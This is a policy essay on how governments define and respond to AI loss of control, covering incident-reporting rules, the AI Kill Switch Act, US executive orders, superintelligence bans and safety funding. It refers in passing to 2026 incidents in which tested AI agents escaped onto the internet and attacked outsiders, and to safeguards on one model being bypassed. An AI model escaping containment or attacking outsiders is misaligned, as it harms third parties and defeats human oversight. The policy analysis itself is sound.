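The wholesaler's one failure to direct the agent is weak evidence that people can't direct it *reliably*, though someone could argue that it counts as a loss of control under the EU code too. The event better fits the code's term "near miss", which means that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to report near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident, so this one would probably stay in a company's files.

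If a thousand wholesalers had the same experience, an official using the Hawley–Blumenthal definition would count a thousand losses of control, and one using California's reports would count none. The two officials could then disagree about how dangerous AI is even though they had the same facts and values.

Without the exclusion for tests in the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would have to report every time a tester provoked a model into misbehaving, and they might test less. But all three disclosures in July and August 2026 concerned tests that reached real outsiders. The bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when OpenAI's agent got onto the internet. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the test was still running. Congress could settle this in advance by excluding only behaviour that affects nobody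 outside the test.

Passive loss of control falls outside all four definitions. For example, officials in a welfare office who have stopped checking an AI system's decisions could still shut it down, and the system may be doing what its designers intended.

### Washington's policy since June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses the danger from AI models that can hack and does not use the phrase "loss of control". It sets up a secret process for measuring models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to need special attention. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Its tests could show that a model is able to break into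 another company's computers, but they aren't designed to find out whether it would do so without being asked.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the order later that month.

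American officials used a law about exports to take two of the world's most advanced AI models offline. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the episode showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. The episode is some evidence against the view that officials see the risk of losing control but can't act on it. However, they acted because of possible misuse, and it's unclear whether they would do the same over a warning sign of lost control.

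The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would supply some of the missing rules. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with computing that cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and it could later go to court.

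The bill also calls for the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version, but it doesn't specify when each would be justified. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) called it "dangerously unclear" who would use shutdown switches, what they would shut off and when. The power to shut a model down helps only if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice when its agent escaped.

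Other proposals would do more than the kill switch. US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set a national standard for risk management, audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Developers' duties would depend on their size. One definition in the bill weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, based on the likelihood and size of both. This would bring risk tolerance into the law, because two officials with the same estimate of the danger could still disagree about whether a model's benefits outweighed it.

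In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. That might remove California's reporting duty. Whether this weakened oversight would depend on which incidents the federal law required companies to report, so the definition of a reportable incident could matter more than whether the rules were state or federal.

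That month the Republican senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance a separate kill-switch bill, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the result doesn't show what most senators thought of the bill.

### The president's reasons

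Trump has given two reasons for refusing to slow AI down. The first is that the danger isn't real. ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Two weeks later he compared the warnings to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change. The second reason is that the United States would lose its lead over China. New evidence about AI could in principle change his mind about the danger, but not how much he values the lead.

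The argument about China can also be based on concern about losing control of AI. If American companies slowed down alone and a less careful developer overtook them, the world might end up in more danger. The obvious remedy would be an agreement for both countries to slow down. Trump rejected cooperation on AI just after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By his reasoning, the United States would have a motive to negotiate only once it was no longer clearly ahead, when it would also have less to offer.

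Garekar (2026) concluded in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that important safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident. The Commerce Department's order in June suggests that the administration may still restrict particular models when it sees a threat to national security.

### Bans on superintelligence and the British call

Several legislators want to ban the most powerful AI. In Britain, the Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry,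 according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

A ban has to define superintelligence rather than loss of control. Sobel's bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. An inspector would have to recognise this ability before anyone built the system, since afterwards might be too late. The bill would therefore also require the steps leading to superintelligence to be monitored and restricted, and a dispute over which ordinary research counts as a step seems almost certain.

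Neither bill looked likely to pass. Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain, and the government had already declined to support a ban. According to Out-Law, the American bill had little chance against a Republican majority that wants faster AI development.

The British government has taken a milder approach. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek such an agreement in 2027. The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

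The ban and Burnham's agreement differ partly because people disagree about whether superintelligent AI can be controlled. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep it under human control. If that is true, a rule that people must keep control would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks engineers will solve the problem can agree to the same rule and keep building. Countries could therefore agree on Burnham's principle without agreeing on any requirement for companies. The United States could also stay out of the agreement, and the companies whose models caused the incidents of 2026 are American.

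### Whether public opinion moves policy

Most Americans want more restraint on AI than their government has imposed. A large majority want the government to keep AI under human control, and after the summer's incidents, half of American adults thought development should pause, according to a poll that Frazier cites. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would one day destroy humanity. But majority opinion has not been enough to decide policy, and in September the president promised that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

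One explanation is that people can want something without basing their vote on it. In AP-NORC's poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as keeping control of AI, so control did not stand out even among the effects of AI. A voter might want both but choose a candidate because of food prices. Politicians would have no reason to fear that voter's opinion on AI unless it mattered more to her, and a poll about AI alone can't show whether it does. Less than two months before the November elections, former president Barack Obama was urging Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, which suggests that they weren't yet campaigning on it much.

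Most Americans also trust neither the leaders of AI companies nor the government's ability to regulate them, the Quinnipiac and Pew surveys found. People who distrust both may support every proposal to control AI but expect none to work. The Rutgers surveys showed that trust follows party loyalty, so Republican voters may be willing to leave the matter to a Republican president.

The attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to have inspired the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its published text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The attack probably brought the bill more attention and perhaps more supporters. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, SB 53 and the president's order also predate the incidents. Events and polls may have more influence on whether such proposals pass than on whether anyone writes them.

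On 21 May, before the disclosures, the president refused to sign an earlier version of his executive order, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He gave the same reason in September, so neither the incidents nor the polls seem to have changed his reasoning.

### Company lobbying

Trump's refusal in May is also the best-documented case of possible lobbying. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the refusal followed phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a narrower order.

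The callers may have changed the policy, but this sequence of events doesn't prove that they did. Trump may already have disliked the draft, and PBS found it unclear how much the two versions differed. The callers could also have supplied the argument about China that he then gave to reporters. Only the drafts and an account of the calls could show what effect the callers had.

Events in September suggest that AI companies can influence policy but not dictate it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported some kind of coordinated slowdown, and Trump turned them down within days. Lobbying seems to work best when it asks a politician for what he already wants. Because Meta and Nvidia opposed a slowdown, Trump could also reject it and still please part of the industry.

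Companies have other opportunities to shape the rules. According to a report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the White House invited AI companies to discuss the framework for reviewing their models. A meeting like this gives companies a chance to raise objections, which the public doesn't have. It isn't evidence of improper influence, and officials need the companies' technical knowledge to design the review.

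Researchers could test voters' influence more directly by comparing members of Congress in close races with those in safe seats. If public opinion drives policy, members in close races should have been quicker to support AI bills after the September polls. If support instead followed donations from technology companies or their opponents, lobbying would be the better explanation. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because donors also prefer to give to politicians who already agree with them.

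### Duties without money

Much of this policy creates work without funding it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests on the most advanced AI, but it provides no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *Review*, 2025). The president's order depends on money that Congress has already approved. It requires officials to find out whether existing grant programmes could support developers of AI tools that detect software flaws. This work would help against hackers, but it is not research on controlling AI.

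Europe's shortage is mainly of staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter called in 2025 for "dramatically" more funding and staff. They wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the AI Act to 200. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly and paying far more than government usually does.

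A unit of 100 would still be small compared with the companies it has to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees in July 2026, according to LinkedIn, or roughly 260 for each member of the enlarged unit. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because many of those employees sell products or handle contracts, some work on safety themselves, and checking a company takes fewer people than running one. It also compares a staffing recommendation from 2025 with company figures from a year later.

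Assuming each of the 100 officials costs €150,000 a year, the unit would need €15 million a year. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million, so the unit's annual budget would be less than a fifth of the computing cost of one such system. The $100 million is a legal threshold, not a measure of what any company spends.

Companies' own spending on safety is harder to judge. The EU code requires them to devote "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing to managing the risks, but it doesn't set an amount. California's law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but not how much they spend on it. Even a published budget would be open to dispute, because some work improves both safety and sales. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more closely makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company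 could count her salary as spending on safety or on product development.

Totals for research grants leave out the safety researchers whom companies employ. Comparing all safety spending with all spending on AI capabilities can also mislead, because a data centre costs far more than a well-designed test. Comparing how many researchers work on each and how much computing they can use would be more useful. The time available for testing matters too. The EU code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for evaluating most serious risks, and the president's order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its wider release. If a test reveals something alarming in the fourth week, little time remains to investigate it.

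### How remote risks and shared duties reduce spending

People who believe loss of control is very unlikely see safeguards as a waste of money. Suppose an AI escape at a company would cause $10 billion in damage, and a monitoring system costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of one.

| What the managers believe | Expected saving per year | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the company would pay for all the damage | $5 million | Yes |
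| The chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the company would pay for all the damage | $0.5 million | No |
| The chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, but the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage | $0.5 million | No |

The managers in the last two rows make the same decision for different reasons. Better evidence could persuade those who underestimate the chance, but not those who expect most of the losses to fall on other people, because their estimate is already right. The second group would need a law that made the company liable or required monitoring. Governments that follow the deficit model and assume that companies spend too little out of ignorance may therefore pay for briefings when they should be changing the rules.

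Organisations can also each leave responsibility for safety to another. One British parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop dangerous systems. Companies may expect the government to set limits, while the government relies on companies to tell it what their models can do. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environment online may be a small example, if the company and its testing partner each assumed that the other had closed the connection.

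Governments are also tempted to let each other pay for safeguards. If a testing programme cost $30 million a year and gave each of ten countries $5 million in safety benefits, it would be worth having, but no country would gain enough to pay for it alone. Contributions of $3 million each would solve the problem. An international agreement like Burnham's could arrange them even if countries never settled what human control means.

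### The case that spending is adequate or misdirected

Some people would deny that society spends too little on preventing loss of control, perhaps including the sceptical forecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. Even a chance that small could justify considerable spending, given what is at stake, but not obviously more than governments spend on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Companies also have commercial reasons to spend on safety, as Zuckerberg argues.

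The incidents of 2026 support another objection, that money was not lacking. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both had skilled staff whose job was to test dangerous models, and closing the internet connections through which the models reached outsiders would have cost very little. In these cases, clearer responsibility and a rule about who must approve internet access would have done more than a larger research budget. Research money may matter more for the models' willingness to attack outsiders, since nobody yet has a reliable way to train that out of them.

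Others think the proposed safeguards are the wrong ones. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that compulsory kill switches would make critical infrastructure less secure. The Clipper chip was an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to gain access, which critics feared others would find too. Attackers could likewise target a kill switch, and triggering it might stop a hospital's systems. The comparison is imperfect, because developers of online models can already cut off access to them, whereas the Clipper chip would have put a new weakness into every device. But the risk of attack is still a good reason to protect the switch carefully and to keep a backup for any essential service that depends on AI.

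Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues would put more effort into resilience. The president's order does some of this by directing agencies to strengthen their computer security and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities do the same. Better security helps protect hospitals from both criminals and escaped AI agents, so people who disagree about loss of control could still support paying for it. It would not help the welfare office, where the danger is that staff forget how to assess claims. Paying a few experienced assessors to keep deciding cases by hand would protect the office better than a kill switch, because someone would still know how to do the work after the system was shut off.
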